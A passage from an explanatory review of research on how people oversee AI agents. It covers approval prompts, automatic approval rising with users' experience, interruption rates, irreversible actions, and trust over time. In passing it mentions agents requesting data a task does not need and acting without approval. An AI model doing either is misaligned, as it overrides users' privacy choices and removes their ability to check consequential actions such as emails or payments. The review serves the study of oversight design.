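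Across all the questions, 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once, even though the researchers had first asked about their privacy concerns and every question included a warning that the assistant might request data it did not need. Willingness to delegate varied with the subject. Participants chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment, 32% about shopping and 22% about finance.

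In five of the 20 questions, the assistant asked for data the task did not require. For these five, 74.4% of people chose "always" at least once, compared with 82.8% for the ordinary questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that people became more cautious when they saw the assistant make a mistake.

The drop is weak evidence by itself, because people had only five chances to choose "always" instead of 15. Someone who picks it one time in ten has a 79% chance of doing so at least once in 15 questions, but only 41% in five. The answers about refusing are more convincing, because the share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8% despite there being fewer chances to choose it. Many people evidently noticed the unnecessary requests.

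They may have refused only the data the agent did not need, as a person with well-calibrated trust would, without trusting the agent less in general. They also still shared a lot of unnecessary data. They shared it 78.2% of the time when they thought it was needed, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary. So a prompt worked much better if the user already knew what the task required.

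People who said they trusted AI tools more tended to choose "always share" more often, but the effect was not strong. A company that wants to know what users will permit should therefore consider the type of data and the task before trust scores. The choices were hypothetical, so real ones may differ.

### How delegation changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best records of how real users change over time. It covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the default was to ask for approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions let every action be approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

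More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as a sign that trust grows steadily. That is plausible, but people can also turn off prompts because they are tired of them, as several practitioners said in the interviews described earlier, or because they want to get more done. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted automated review completed about 25% more code changes. Some people may also have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to find the setting.

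The experienced users were unusual too. The records cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the report five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Most people who disliked the agent or had a bad accident with it would have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. The records therefore do not show that a typical new user would become twice as likely to turn off approval.

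Data from Anthropic's staff provide some evidence that the extra freedom was justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and these users worked for the company that made it.

### Are interruptions a substitute for approval?

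Anthropic argues that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. They need to be able to intervene, but they don't need to approve every action. Anthropic warns regulators against requiring approval for each action, since that would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The technology news site The Decoder read the same figures more sceptically and said that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let 91% of turns run without stopping the agent.

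The two rates are also hard to compare. A new user who sees a bad command in an approval prompt can deny it. Once the prompts are off, the same user has to interrupt the agent instead. Some of the extra interruptions may replace denials, so a fair comparison would count both. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction no matter how closely the user watches.

In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have stopped overreach, but Anthropic does not report how many. An interruption rate is evidence that people are paying some attention, but it doesn't measure how many unwanted actions they miss.

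Whether being able to interrupt an agent is an adequate substitute for approving its actions depends mostly on what the agent is doing. A programmer who sees a bad edit can stop the agent, restore the file and run the tests again. Anthropic accepts that software is unusually easy to supervise this way. An interruption usually comes too late for an email or a payment, as it would have for Fowler's eggs, so replacing approval with interruption means a real loss of oversight for these actions.

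Keeping approval for these actions would require few prompts. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that stopped only for those would ask about once in every 125 actions. The rate would be much higher for an agent whose main job is answering email. The 0.8% figure is also uncertain, because Claude classified the actions and could not always tell real ones from tests.

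The agent can also pause on its own to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Only 11% of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, the kind of pause Morae's users liked. These pauses depend on the agent recognising that it is unsure, so they offer little protection when it is confidently wrong.

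Anthropic will find it harder to repeat this comparison now that automated review is the default on its plans. A session without approval prompts no longer means that the user chose to turn them off.

### Trust over days and weeks

No published study appears to have varied how often an agent asks for approval and then followed people's trust over real days or weeks. Pochampally and colleagues call for research on different levels of prompting and on longer use.

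The closest study is by Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*. Thirty people read simulated records of an agent's work over a week and rated their trust at days 2, 4 and 7. In one record, the agent kept making suggestions after the user had told it to act. In another, it acted when it should have asked for approval. Trust fell sharply after a single mismatch between what the user wanted and what the agent did, even though the work was correct, and trust did not always recover when the agent went back to doing what the user preferred.

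If needless asking and unapproved action both reduce trust, no fixed number of prompts will suit everyone. A user who has said "just do it" will see another question as the agent's failure to listen. The readers spent only minutes reading about a week, and they didn't experience the irritation of answering the prompts or benefit from the finished work.

People may be more forgiving in real use. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an observational study of conversational AI use, found that enthusiasm and use often rose steeply at the beginning and held up after serious failures. This contradicts the common idea that trust grows with each success and shrinks with each failure. But a wrong answer in a conversation is easier to forgive than an email the user never approved. People may also keep using a system they trust less, which is another reason to measure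 stated trust and delegation separately.

Together, the shorter studies support a few cautious predictions. More prompts about routine steps probably wouldn't raise stated trust much, and over several weeks they would lead many people to choose broad permissions. A prompt before an email or a payment is more likely to protect trust, because a single unapproved action can do lasting damage. Neither kind of prompt would calibrate trust much better unless people later learned which of their approvals were mistakes. He and colleagues suggest feedback on the agent's performance as one way to do this.

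A proper test would randomly assign people to approve either every step or only consequential actions for a month, using an agent that makes a few harmless planted mistakes. The researchers would record what people say about the agent, which permissions they grant and which mistakes they catch. Simulated users would be a poor substitute. When Oh and colleagues had language models rate trust, the scores mostly followed how well the agent did the work and changed relatively little when it took more or less initiative than the user wanted.
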